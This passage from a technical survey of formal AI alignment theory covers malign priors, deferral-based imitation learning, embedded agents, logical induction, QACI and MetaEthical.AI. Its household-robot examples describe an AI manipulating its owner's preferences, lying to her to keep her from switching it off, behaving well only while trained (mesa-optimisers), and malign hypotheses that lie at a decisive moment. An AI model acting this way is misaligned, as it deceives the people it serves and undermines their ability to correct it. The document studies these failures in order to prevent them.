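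If the robot treats its influence as starting at the forecast, it has to discard everything she came to value afterwards. If it counts from the switch instead, it has a reason to follow a policy whose reputation makes future owners easy to please. A vague forecast gives the robot less to exploit because it depends only loosely on what the robot would do.

Knowing that only her past will count, the owner might also spend a month pretending to love gardening so that the robot gives her garden priority. A robot that has only watched her for that month could easily be fooled, but one that knows her whole program should be able to see the pretence, since the program includes what she would do if she thought nobody was keeping a record.

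Even without anticipation, the robot may misjudge when it began to influence the user. If it picks a moment that is too early, it serves values she has since outgrown for her own reasons. If it picks one that is too late, it treats some of its own effects on her as part of her past. The robot can identify the user by a strong connection, such as the four bits about its display that reached the owner in the study. To find when its influence began, it has to detect even the weakest connection, because one bit can be enough to switch her from the attic to the lawn.

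A late date matters most when the robot can foresee and exploit it. Suppose the robot can give the owner an early nudge that makes her say "the lawn" and rules out an honest answer later. Let $q$ be the probability that the test misses the nudge and counts her new wish as an old one. The nudge is worth $5(1-q)+10q$, which exceeds the 7 from asking honestly when $q$ is above 0.4. If the robot doesn't know that the nudge affects her, it has no such incentive, but it may still learn the wrong goal.

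### Misleading the present user

Even if the date is chosen perfectly, the present owner can still interfere by switching the robot off, locking the shed or calling the manufacturer. Suppose the robot has correctly inferred that her past self wanted the lawn mown, which is worth 10. If it tells her its plan, she will stop it with probability 0.3, perhaps because she now prefers wild flowers. Lying to her gains $0.3\cdot10=3$ in expectation, so the robot lies unless the inferred function assigns a loss of more than 3 to deceiving her.

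Many people would object to such a lie strongly enough to prevent it. This protection depends on the values the robot infers, so it fails if the robot underestimates how much the owner minds. It also weakens as the stakes rise. If the robot thinks its plan is worth 1,000 and everything else stays the same, the lie gains 300. The past-only rule does not help, because the robot would be deceiving the owner without changing any value that the rule counts.

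## Hypotheses that contain agents of their own

A robot that wants exactly what its owner wants can still harm her if it believes something false, such as that every jar with a red lid is safe. Most false beliefs are accidents. But some programs in the Solomonoff prior predict the robot's camera frames by simulating intelligent beings, and those beings might want the robot to believe something for their own reasons.

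### Optimisers that training finds

The best-known form of this worry comes from machine learning. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible plans or outputs for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. Training searches through possible neural networks for one that does a given task well. If the network it finds is itself an optimiser, they call it a mesa-optimiser. The mesa-optimiser's objective may differ from the one the engineers trained it on.

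Suppose engineers train the household robot to tidy rooms, and training produces a network that searches for plans to leave as much floor visible as possible. This looks the same as tidying in the training houses, but in the owner's house the robot puts her letters in the bin. A more dangerous network would understand that it was in training, tidy properly while the engineers were watching, and pursue its own objective afterwards.

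*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* restates the problem in terms of beliefs by treating the models a learner can form as its hypotheses. A malign mesa-optimiser is then a hypothesis that contains a malign agent. If the learner's initial beliefs differ too much from the user's, it may converge on a hypothesis she would not have endorsed, a failure of what Kosoy calls epistemic alignment. Her version is broader than Hubinger's in that it also covers the belief about red lids, which involves no second agent. It fits less well when a network chooses actions directly without predicting anything, because such a network isn't a hypothesis about the world.

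Kosoy gives two examples. In the first, a metacognitive agent is certain that running a program never has side effects, so it may run one that simulates a malign agent, which then escapes into the computer. The second is Paul Christiano's 2016 argument that the Solomonoff prior itself is malign.

### Who might live inside a short program

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out Christiano's argument in detail. Several kinds of program could predict what the robot's camera will show next. One simulates the house. Another simulates the whole universe from its beginning and picks out the camera. A third simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours and broadcast what the camera will show. The prior penalises a program's length but not its running time, so the third kind could have the most weight if that universe is simple enough.

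Xu uses Conway's Game of Life to estimate how simple such a universe could be. In a suitable programming language, the rules take about 6 bytes. He guesses that 8 bytes could specify a starting pattern from which intelligent life would eventually evolve, and 2 more could specify which cell to read and how often. The total is 16 bytes, or 128 bits, though he considers anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes reasonable. By comparison, he thinks the observations behind an important decision would contain at least a million bytes.

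The figure for the starting pattern is the weakest of these, because nobody has shown that any pattern of that size leads to intelligent life. A prior that penalised running time would also give much less weight to a universe that has to run for billions of years before intelligent life appears. Kosoy doubts that this would remove the danger. She thinks a learner could take a simulation hypothesis seriously without running the simulation, as long as it preferred simple explanations, had a Cartesian viewpoint and was intelligent enough to reason about what simple universes contain.

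The next assumption is that some of these beings want to influence whoever uses the prior. They might discover that their physics is simple, infer that their behaviour affects the prior's predictions, and see a chance to gain resources in other universes. In a discussion under *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano points out that they need not be very committed to the idea. If they make the attempt with probability 1%, the penalty to their hypothesis is only about 7 bits.

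The agents inside a hypothesis would have to study a vast number of other civilisations to know what to broadcast, and might prefer to use the computing power for themselves. Civilisations with opposite goals might cancel out each other's influence. Xu replies that a single simple universe may have most of the influence over any given decision. If a hundred universes are equally influential, each could make the attempt with probability 1% and expect a hundredth of the gains.

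In *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument*, nostalgebraist (2024) raises a more basic objection. The Solomonoff prior is uncomputable, so beings inside a computable program can't run it to find out what it predicts. One commenter on the post accepts that a malign hypothesis has to use a more efficient method than the learner that contains it, but argues that such differences are common because the same problem usually has both fast and slow solutions. This is plausible for ordinary prediction, but it doesn't show that the beings could identify the robot's decisions precisely enough to exploit them.

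### Can they control the prediction?

The beings also have to put their message where the program will read it, and they can't see which part of their universe that is. *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like* treats this as close to a proof that they would fail. Suppose they live in a Turing machine whose output depends on 80 instructions, each of which can write 0, write 1 or do nothing. Even if they know every other rule of the machine, there are $3^{80}$ possible sets of output instructions, and nothing they observe favours one over another. A guess would be right with probability about $2^{-127}$.

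Christiano answers that the beings only have to do better than the plain hypothesis. Very few output rules read a particular camera on Earth, whose builders knew nothing about the underlying machine. The beings can ignore the rules they can't influence and send their message through many channels at once, for example by arranging star-sized clumps of matter or producing collisions at energies never seen before. He thinks the rules they could control greatly outnumber those that read the camera. Nobody has calculated either number, so the dispute remains open.

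Finally, the beings have to predict accurately until an important moment and then lie. Xu argues that this doesn't require a longer program, because the beings themselves decide to lie. The program contains only the laws of their universe, which are the same before and after the lie, so it needs no extra code to change its predictions after $N$ correct steps.

The error bound on Solomonoff's method limits how much these agents can mislead the robot. If their program starts with a million times the weight of the true one, a lead of about 20 bits, the robot's total excess error is also limited to about 20 bits. A single confident lie uses all of it, because the program is eliminated as soon as the robot sees the real frame. But if the lie is about which berries are safe, the robot may act on it before seeing that frame.

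Some lies are never tested against observations because they concern actions the robot doesn't take. Suppose the program predicts a fire if the robot leaves the front door locked and an ordinary evening if the robot unlocks it. The robot unlocks the door and has an ordinary evening, so its observations agree with the program. The error bound covers only predictions about actions the robot actually takes.

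### What the bridge rule costs

A calculation shows why Kosoy connects this argument with Cartesian privilege. Three of the figures come from the estimates above: 14 bytes for the rules and starting pattern, a 1% chance that the beings make the attempt, and one chance in $3^{80}$ of controlling the output. The other figures are invented. The plain hypothesis has to pick out the robot's camera from everything else in our universe. The beings care only about cameras that guide important decisions, so suppose they choose one of about a billion.

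| Cost in bits | Plain hypothesis | Simulation hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and starting pattern of the other universe | 0 | 112 |
| The beings make the attempt | 0 | 7 |
| Their message reaches the output | 0 | 127 |
| Our physics | 300 | 300 |
| Picking out the camera | 296 | 30 |
| Total | 596 | 576 |

The simulation hypothesis is 20 bits shorter than the plain one, so the robot starts out believing it is about a million times as likely. If both predict the camera frames equally well, seeing more frames will not change these odds.

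The result depends heavily on the length of the bridge rule. If the rule took 256 bits instead of 296, the plain hypothesis would be a million times as likely as the simulation. If it took 10,000 bits, the plain hypothesis's probability would be negligible by comparison. The plain hypothesis might also use the beings' shortcut. If 200 bits are enough to define "a camera that guides an important decision", its bridge rule needs only 230 bits in total, and it beats the simulation by 46 bits.

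Xu thinks the beings can also concentrate on learners whose programming language happens to make their universe easy to describe. He guesses that this applies to between one universe in a million and one in a billion, which is worth 20 to 30 bits. If they also ignore all but the most important thousandth of decisions, they gain another 10 bits. These figures, which are also guesses, would widen the simulation's lead in the table. Together they would outweigh the plain hypothesis's 20-bit lead under the 256-bit rule.

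### What changes for a physicalist

A physicalist robot looks for its own program anywhere in the universe, so its hypotheses need no bridge rule. The table loses its row for the camera. It also loses the row for the output, because the robot isn't reading a message from another universe. If the beings simulate the whole of our universe, the plain hypothesis takes 300 bits and the simulation takes $112+7+300=419$, so the plain hypothesis is now 119 bits shorter.

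This removes only part of the simulation's advantage. The figure of 300 bits for our physics is based on the assumption that the beings pick one universe to simulate out of a great many. If they simulate every universe with laws as short as ours, their hypothesis takes only 119 bits and has an advantage of 181 bits. No one can replace these figures with real ones until someone defines a simplicity prior for physicalist hypotheses.

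Kosoy's main reply relies on the robot and its user reaching the same conclusion about simulations, whether or not they reject them. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* states this as the informal Physicalist Agreement Conjecture, which holds that two physicalist agents in the same universe, with similar priors and mostly the same evidence, will converge to similar beliefs. Infra-Bayesian physicalism has no general rule for updating beliefs, so Kosoy uses "beliefs" to mean something closer to behaving as if one held them.

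She argues that the corresponding claim is false for Cartesian agents. Suppose Alice is much more influential than Bob. Beings who want influence have more reason to simulate what Alice sees, so she should assign a higher probability than Bob does to being in a simulation. Even if Bob also concludes that he is in one, he will imagine different simulators, who are interested in him. Their priors may look identical when written down, but each is about that agent's own observations.

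Now suppose that both are physicalists and that Alice often sees Bob. Anyone simulating Alice's experiences accurately also has to simulate Bob, so his program runs in the simulation too. As a physicalist, Bob thinks he might be in the simulation, even though the simulators built it to simulate Alice. Alice and Bob should therefore give the simulation hypothesis similar credence. If Alice is the robot and Bob is its owner, the robot won't act on a simulation hypothesis that its owner would have no reason to share.

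The argument helps answer an old doubt about Christiano's conclusion. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) recalls thinking that if a sound method of prediction gives a simulation serious weight, people should too, so the simulation isn't an attack. He has since partly changed his mind. Kosoy's Cartesian example shows one way his original reasoning can fail, because a belief that is reasonable from the robot's position may be unreasonable from its owner's.

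A commenter on Wyeth's post suggests that the problem is more about decision theory than belief. If the robot would never do what the simulators want, they have no reason to simulate it. A policy of refusing might protect a robot that recognises an attempt to influence it. The policy helps less if the robot has a false belief about berries, because then it sees no demand to refuse.

A Cartesian robot might also learn to reason like a physicalist, much as people eventually stopped placing the Earth at the centre of the universe. Kosoy suspects that this could make matters worse, because the hypothesis that did the reasoning might itself be a physicalist agent whose goal is to remain the robot's favoured hypothesis. The robot would then have an agent in its own mind in place of the one in a simulated universe.

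### Where agreement could fail

The argument about Alice and Bob works only if the simulation is good enough to run Bob's program. If the simulators save effort by using a crude copy of the owner, her program doesn't run in the simulation, so she has no reason to think she might be in it. The robot's program does run there, so the robot and its owner can disagree again. Kosoy's suggested remedy, an agent detector that accepts crude copies, would let the robot count the copy as its user, but would not by itself give the real owner the robot's beliefs.

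The owner may also not be a physicalist, and the conjecture doesn't apply to her if she takes her own viewpoint as the starting point for everything. This is one attraction of Kosoy's transcartesian agent, which reasons from the user's privileged viewpoint. For such an agent, the complexity of the user's bridge rule would count against a hypothesis, so the agent could come to believe in a simulation that a physicalist would dismiss. Kosoy doesn't count this as misalignment, since the user would find the same hypothesis convincing, but it could still lead them both into a serious mistake.

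Differences between the robot's and the owner's priors also matter. If the other universe's laws are 20 bits shorter in the robot's language than in the owner's, the robot's prior odds on that universe are about a million times hers. Shared evidence may eventually settle which hypothesis is true, but not if the two agree until an irreversible step. The agents inside a malign hypothesis have a strong reason to make it differ from the true one at exactly that point, so Kosoy's hope that traps won't make the difference in priors critical is least secure here.

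### Asking when the hypotheses disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) offer a protection that doesn't need physicalism in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Their learner tries to act as a human demonstrator would. When its leading hypotheses about her disagree, it asks her to choose the action. Their results don't require the world to restart after a mistake, so they cover settings where some mistakes can't be undone.

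The learner ranks its models of the demonstrator by their current weights $w_1\ge w_2\ge\ldots$ and takes the $n$th seriously if

$$w_n\ge\alpha\sum_{m\le n}w_m,$$

where $\alpha$ is a small number that the designers choose. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of these models gives, and takes the action with that probability. It uses whatever probability is left over to ask.

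Suppose the robot is considering two models of its owner. The first gives probability 0.7 to her watering the plants, 0.2 to waiting and 0.1 to opening the window. The second gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The robot takes each action with the lowest probability that either model gives it, which is 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and asks her with the remaining probability of 0.2. Now add a malign model that has made the same predictions as the first for years but today gives probability 1 to her unlocking the front door. Every action now has probability zero under at least one model, so the robot is certain to ask. If she then waters the plants, the malign model's probability drops to zero.

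This works because the robot never has to decide which hypothesis is malign. As long as the true model is among those it takes seriously, it takes only actions she might take. If it asks with probability $\theta$, its chance of taking any given action is at most $1+\theta$ times hers.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model always stays in the set with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, where $w$ is its initial weight. They also limit how often the learner asks. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$ and $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions, then

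$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^3\Big]\le|\mathcal A|\,\alpha^{-3}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big).$$

The learner may keep asking forever, but less and less often. Another theorem shows that if an event is sufficiently unlikely when the demonstrator acts throughout, it is also unlikely when the learner takes over. This theorem requires that the demonstrator and the world respond to an action in the same way regardless of who chose it.

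The guarantee is numerically weak. With three actions, $w=1/1{,}000$ and $\alpha=1/100{,}000$, the true model stays in the set with probability at least 0.99, but the right-hand side is about $7\times10^{19}$. The robot could ask its owner a question every second for two trillion years without exceeding that limit. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether a better bound is possible.

Their learner did far better in a toy example. It imitated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients, each of whom leaves if the recommendations clearly don't match their tastes. It began with about half a million models of the agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left. About three in eight steps called for a recommendation, so it asked for help on roughly 4% of the steps that required a decision. However, the half million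 models included none that would predict the agent correctly until a good moment to deviate.

Malign models make the bound much worse. If they start with a million times the weight of the true model, $w$ is at most about $2^{-20}$, and $\alpha$ has to be smaller still. The bound grows as $1/w^4$, so it is about $10^{24}$ times larger than for a true model that starts near the highest weight. Cohen and colleagues suggest letting the demonstrator act alone at first, so that the true model gains weight as other models mispredict her actions. This helps against models that are wrong early on, but a malign model may predict her actions correctly throughout that period.

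Kosoy raises a similar problem for any system that pauses when its hypotheses conflict. A system that pauses at every small conflict never acts, but one that ignores hypotheses with little weight may ignore the true one, because a Cartesian learner can consider malign hypotheses astronomically more likely than the true one. Physicalism and deferral could therefore complement each other, since a prior that favors malign hypotheses less would also let the robot ask fewer questions.

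The theorems also assume that the true model of the demonstrator is among the learner's hypotheses, which Cohen and colleagues call infeasible in many settings. They hope a close approximation would be enough. But Kosoy tells Filan in the interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* that a Bayesian learner with no correct hypothesis about the odd-numbered bits of a sequence may fail to learn a simple rule that governs the even ones. Similarly, a robot with no correct model of how its owner chooses music might discard the best model of how she handles medicine.

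Even with a perfect model, the robot would only be imitating her, forgotten plants included.

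## Other formal models of embedded agents and of values located in a modelled world

Kosoy and Appel make the agent part of its world by removing the boundary between the two. Most other attempts start from AIXI and change it as little as possible. This makes theorems easier to prove, but it usually leaves the agent's values defined over its percepts, as they are in AIXI.

### Agents that the world computes

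Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, change AIXI more than most. They do it in two steps.

The first step is to move the agent's code and memory into the environment. At each moment, the household robot proposes the code to run next, and the environment determines which code actually runs. A software update or a power surge is then an ordinary event in the model. For any agent, there is an environment that detects its code and always gives it a reward of 0, while giving every other agent a reward of 1. Therefore, no reward-maximiser can do as well as every other agent in every environment, even in the long run.

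After this step an outside computer still runs the code, instantly and at no cost. The second step gives that job to the environment as well, so the robot can compute only as much as its processor allows. Actions and observations disappear from the formula. Let $\pi_t$ be the contents of the robot's region of the world at step $t$, and let $\rho$ give the probability of those contents given all the earlier ones. The value of a history is

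$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big],$$

where $u$ is the utility function and $\gamma_t$ the weight of step $t$. The best agent is the starting program $\pi_1$, up to some maximum length, with the highest value. AIXI's formula has a maximum at every future action. This one has none, because the only free choice belongs to the programmers, and physics does the rest.

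Orseau and Ring use the Game of Life to illustrate how values fit into their theory. An agent starts as a square of cells, and its utility is 1 while a certain pattern, its "heart", survives. Gliders from outside can destroy the heart. The best starting pattern is the one whose heart is expected to last longest, whether or not anything in the pattern represents a heart. The region can also grow to cover the whole grid, so utility could depend on every live cell in the world. A robot's utility could likewise depend on bedrooms it never sees. But the designers have to supply $u$, and the theory doesn't explain how an agent might learn it from a person or define where the agent ends. Once the agent interacts with its surroundings, $\pi_t$ only picks out part of the world.

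The formula is hard to use because nobody knows $\rho$, as Orseau and Ring admit. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that the framework has no rule for working out $\rho$, since it assumes nothing about what the agent observes. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. The model defines what a programmer should want to build but gives almost no guidance on how to build it.

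An agent that treats its future selves as part of the world also has to decide how far to trust them. *New paper* (2014), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on this problem. Suppose a robot must fix a dripping tap, and any day will do. It reasons that if it leaves the tap today, tomorrow's version of itself will make sure the tap gets fixed. Every later version reasons the same way, so the tap is never fixed. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. In their logical model, the simple ways of preventing it leave the agent unable to justify even obviously safe changes to its own code.

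*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) models an embedded agent as an automaton inside an environment that can simulate any algorithm. It shows that the size of the automaton's internal state space limits the agent's capacity. An external reward is optional in this model.

### Agents that can predict one another

Two AIXIs in the same house could not model each other. AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so none of them contains another AIXI. This is an extreme case of the grain of truth problem. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* why adding the missing hypothesis doesn't help. If the first agent adds the second agent's policy to its hypotheses, its beliefs change, and so may its best reply. The second agent then has to add that new reply, which may change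 its own policy, and so on. The agents need a class of hypotheses that already contains the best replies of agents that use it.

Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way to build one in 2015 with reflective oracles. A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. Each question is whether a given program, run on a given input, outputs 1 with probability greater than a given number $p$. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above $p$ and no if it is below, but may answer at random if it is exactly $p$.

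That freedom to randomise removes the paradox of the robot that does the opposite of what its model predicts. Suppose the robot asks the oracle whether it will open the window with probability greater than one half, then opens it if the answer is no and leaves it shut if the answer is yes. Either definite answer would be false. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the robot opens the window with probability exactly one half, the one case where the oracle is allowed to randomise.

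In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein prove that some reflective oracle is limit computable. A program can therefore print a series of guesses at each of the oracle's answers that eventually settles down, although nobody can tell when it has. With such an oracle, a single class of environments can include every computable environment and also environments that contain other ideal Bayesian agents with beliefs over the same class. The paper also shows that certain agents that use Thompson sampling come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium in any computable game, even one whose rules they don't know at the start. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Agents that use Thompson sampling pick a hypothesis at random according to their current beliefs and act on it for a while.

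This solves the problem for players with unlimited computing power, which may be why Kosoy and Pathak still count it as open. An infra-Bayesian robot uses a less demanding method, leaving the other player's moves unspecified within a credal set. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of the version of AIXI that uses a reflective oracle, but note that it is unclear how an agent with unbounded computation would treat improvements to itself. The reflective-oracle version has the same values as AIXI, since it still maximises a reward that arrives with its observations.

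### Beliefs about computations nobody has run

A robot with a reflective oracle can find out what programs will do. Without one, the robot has to guess, and ordinary probability theory doesn't help because it requires certainty about every logical consequence of what one knows, including whether 13,872,901,381 is prime.

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets a standard for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences. It treats a reasoner's probability for each sentence on day $n$ as the market price that day of a share that pays 1 if the sentence is true. The reasoner meets the standard if no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits in this market while risking only a limited amount.

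Suppose the robot's route planner faces a new problem each day and turns left nine times out of ten. If the market prices "left" at 0.5 every day, a trader who buys one share a day gains 0.4 a day on average, or about 400 after a thousand days. A market that nobody can exploit therefore cannot keep pricing "left" at 0.5.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable algorithm meets the standard. It simulates more and more traders and sets prices at which they cannot profit as a group, much like the imaginary market in Kosoy's work on incomplete models. As a result, each sentence's price converges, and the limiting prices form a consistent probability distribution. The reasoner also learns to expect families of theorems to be true long before it could prove them one by one. If no fast trader can find a pattern in some very distant digits of $\pi$, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches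 0.1.

All of these guarantees concern the long run, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. It also describes only beliefs and has no utility function. An agent that used it to choose would still have trouble predicting the consequences of an action it is sure it won't take. The algorithm also doesn't determine whether the universe runs a given program. The market can assign probabilities to the possible outputs of a program that simulates someone in pain, but the robot can't learn from those probabilities whether anyone is in pain. Physicalism needs the bridge transform to answer that question.

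### The universal agents of 2025

AIXI's beliefs are incomplete. Some of its hypotheses are programs that may stop producing percepts, so the probabilities of the possible next percepts can add up to less than one. Researchers usually interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, by Wyeth and Hutter, also considers the interpretation that the hypothesis makes no prediction about what happens in that case. The hypothesis then represents a credal set containing every way of assigning the missing probability, and the agent can plan for the worst of them.

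The choice can reverse the agent's behaviour. In their example of an agent that picks 1 or 2, always picking 1 was worth 1, and always picking 2 was worth only $2/3$ because of the risk that the interaction ends. Now treat the ending as a gap in the hypothesis. The only rewards in this world are 1 and 2, so in the worst case the agent still gets 1 in every cycle after the gap begins. Always picking 2 is then worth

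$$\sum_t 2^{-t}\big(1+2^{-t}\big)=\tfrac43,$$

and the risky policy wins. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two readings give the same value if a reward of 0 is possible and none is negative, because the worst continuation is then as bad as death. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of dying. They also concede that ignorance does not by itself justify planning for the worst.

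Their guarantee of a best policy covers only continuous utility functions, roughly those whose value the distant future can change only slightly. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. For example, if acting for the first time in cycle $t$ earns a single prize of $1-1/t$, it is always better to wait one more cycle, as with the dripping tap. If a program can approximate a continuous utility function, the beliefs and the policy from below, then a program can also approximate the worst-case value from below.

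The obvious embedded version of AIXI, which Wyeth and Hutter analyse in their other 2025 paper, treats its own actions as evidence about the world it is in. But like AIXI, it is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so none of them matches its own behaviour.

Meulemans and colleagues repair this. Their hypotheses are "universes", each of which generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. The agent updates its beliefs on both, then picks the policy that does best according to

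$$\rho(e_t\mid\text{history},a_t),$$

the probability of the next percept given everything so far and the action. Here $\rho$ is the weighted mixture of all universes. They require $\rho$ to give every action a positive probability after every history, which deals with the robot that was certain not to open the window and so had to divide zero by zero. A single universe in which everything happens at random is enough to guarantee it.

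Updating on its own actions changes how an agent treats its copies, because it takes what it does as evidence about what they will do. Suppose two robots of the same make meet in a narrow lane, and each can give way or push ahead. If both give way, each saves 3 minutes. If both push, each saves 1. If only one pushes, it saves 4 and the other saves nothing. The first robot considers both of its choices equally likely in advance and thinks the other robot will do the same as it does with probability 0.9. It therefore expects to save $0.9\cdot3=2.7$ minutes by giving way and $0.1\cdot4+0.9\cdot1=1.3$ by pushing, so it gives way. An agent that ignores this correlation assigns even odds to the other robot's choices whatever it does. It expects to save 1.5 minutes by giving way and 2.5 by pushing, so it pushes.

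The link between the robots doesn't have to be assumed. If a robot's program takes 5,000 bits to write down, describing a universe with a second copy of it takes only a few extra bits, whereas describing one with an unrelated robot may take thousands. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a Solomonoff prior over universes always makes the agent's policy informative about its surroundings.

The central theorem assumes that the mixture gives some weight to the true universe, including the agent. With probability one, the agent's predictions about the world and about itself then converge to the truth. In games, groups of such agents approach a state in which each does what is best by its own beliefs, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. An agent may still be wrong about what would follow from an action it never takes, because no experience will correct that belief.

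To satisfy the assumption, they adapt reflective oracles and also prove the existence of a new device, the reflective universal inductor. It answers questions about the agents' shared predictor $\rho$, which is a mixture over programs that use the device. Unlike a reflective oracle, it doesn't assign outputs to programs that never halt. However, every agent has to use the same prior, and each can consult the device only a limited number of times per action, so it can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. The known proof that repeatedly planning one step ahead amounts to planning without limit needs a condition that fails for Solomonoff mixtures.

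These agents also maximise reward, and their way of updating would cause problems if they had to learn values instead. Take the robot whose owner wants either the attic sorted or the lawn mown. Asking her was worth 7, and mowing without asking was worth 5. Suppose that in most of the universes where the robot mows, it does so because the owner wants a mown lawn. Given that it mows, the robot then puts the probability that she wants this at 0.8, so mowing without asking scores $0.8\cdot10=8$, which is more than asking. The robot has treated its own choice as evidence of what she wants. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, the learning process is riggable. Experience should weaken the correlation as the robot's model of itself improves, but the robot may mow many lawns without asking before that happens.

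### QACI: a file and a question nobody asked

Tamsin Leake's proposal, QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval), starts from the problem of value learning. Like computational superimitation, it finds a person inside a computational description of the world, but it does so by looking for a piece of data instead of an agent.

Leake and Persson's *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal* defines a goal for an AI mathematically, with what they believe are most of the critical details. Before the AI is switched on, a computer gives the user a large file of random bits, the "question", and she has a fixed time, say a week, to produce another file, the "answer". Later, the AI considers programs that might compute the world, giving simpler ones more weight, and looks for the two files in each. It then works out what the answer would have been if the question file had contained something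 else, such as a request to describe the utility function the AI should have. To do this, it replaces the bits, runs the modelled world forward for a week and reads the result. If a week is too short, the answer can specify a further question for another counterfactual week, and the chain can continue for as long as needed. The AI pursues whatever goal comes out at the end.

The file is large so that the AI can recognise it. A one-gigabyte file has 8 billion bits. There are at most $2^{1{,}000}$ 1,000-bit rules for where to look, and each would find the right bits by chance with probability $2^{-8{,}000{,}000{,}000}$, so a short rule that finds the file has almost certainly found the real one or a copy of it.

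This approach avoids several of the problems that superimitation faces. The AI doesn't need an agency measure or a threshold that separates people from flies. It also doesn't need to work out whether the owner's smoking reflects her values, because she can say what she thinks of cigarettes. The week is in the past, so the AI gains nothing by drugging her now. And the laws of physics can settle the counterfactual, which is the kind Chalmers used against Putnam.

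QACI's main weak point is finding the right copy of the file. *the qaci alignment plan table of contents* lists this under its own heading, the "blob location problem". The question exists on the laptop's disk, in its memory and on a backup drive. If the AI changes the backup copy, the owner still reads the random file, so her answer doesn't depend on what the AI asks. A more contrived rule might find the original file but insert the new question in a form that she can't read or that damages the laptop. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* introduces a "carver", which splits a world into a piece of data and everything else. It can then extract the corresponding data from a different world or insert new data there. According to the post, a carver is expected to return garbage in the immense majority of other worlds, and the hope is that the cases that work will agree with each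 other enough to outweigh the noise.

That hope needs a proof, because the AI would act on the outcome with great force. The noise may also not be random. QACI weights its hypotheses by simplicity, so it is also vulnerable to malign hypotheses, and a being who controls one could supply its own answer file. Even if the simulation is faithful, the result depends on how the owner behaves when she opens the file and finds a message instead of the random bits she expected. She will realise that the week is counterfactual and that the future may depend on what she writes by Friday.

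### MetaEthical.AI: reading values from a brain

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI, described in *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, assumes unlimited computation and a complete low-level causal model of the world, including the adult human brains in it. The AI attributes beliefs and values to each brain directly from this model, in two stages.

In the first stage it looks for a decision algorithm that has the same structure as the brain's causal processes and gives the shortest description of the brain's behaviour. Ku adds a principle of charity, which favours algorithms that make the person out to be reasonable. The second stage assigns meanings to the algorithm's symbols. The simplest symbols refer to sensations, and the rest get their meaning from their logical and causal connections to those. "Fire", for example, might refer to whatever causes a certain warmth and flicker.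 On that reading, the owner loves the fire and not the warmth, so a headset would not satisfy that love. It is less clear what "ghost" would refer to for Wentworth's believer.

The brain's structure provides evidence about the owner's values that her behaviour doesn't. Suppose two algorithms describe her smoking equally briefly. In one she simply wants cigarettes, and in the other she wants to stop but a craving overrides the wish. If her brain contains a state that acts as a wish to stop, only the second algorithm matches it. Ku also wants to capture how people decide what to value, not just what they value now. If the owner's own standards for choosing her desires count against the craving, the AI can leave the craving out of her values, whereas an AI using Kosoy's agency measure would have bought her the cigarettes.

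The proposal assumes a complete causal model of the world and of the brain. Nobody has such a model of even one brain, and the proposal doesn't describe how to approximate one. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also applies to it. Ku has to decide how many bits of description charity is worth and how closely an algorithm must match the brain, and facts about the brain don't determine either choice. If the match can be loose, Putnam's objection applies again, and a rock can count as implementing a mind with any set of values.

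Another worry is that a single philosophical mistake would affect everything the AI does. A reply in the discussion of *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* accepts that such a design may be brittle, and proposes checking whether the programmed theory matches what people mean by "ought" and ideally building in a way for the theory to correct itself. The design was first written as set-theoretic code, and *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* gives a more readable outline. The code makes the specification precise enough to criticise, but it is not evidence that the procedure would attribute the right values to anyone.

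### How the models compare

The models with the strongest theorems about learning mostly still use a reward or a utility function over histories. Models that define values over the world itself have few or no theorems about learning those values.

| Model | Domain of values | How it locates the agent or person | Assumptions about other agents | Main proved results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space-time embedded agents | Contents of a region, up to the whole world | The programmers choose its starting bits, after which the boundary may blur | None, since they are part of the environment | No reward-maximiser matches every rival in all environments; none about learning |
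| AIXI with a reflective oracle | Rewards in the percepts | Fixed channels for actions and percepts | They may be equally powerful and use the same oracle | A limit-computable oracle exists; some agents approach Nash equilibrium |
| Logical induction | None | Doesn't locate one | None | A computable reasoner exists that no polynomial-time trader can exploit |
| AIXI with general utility | Histories of actions and percepts | Fixed channels | They must fit into a computable environment | A best policy exists for continuous utility |
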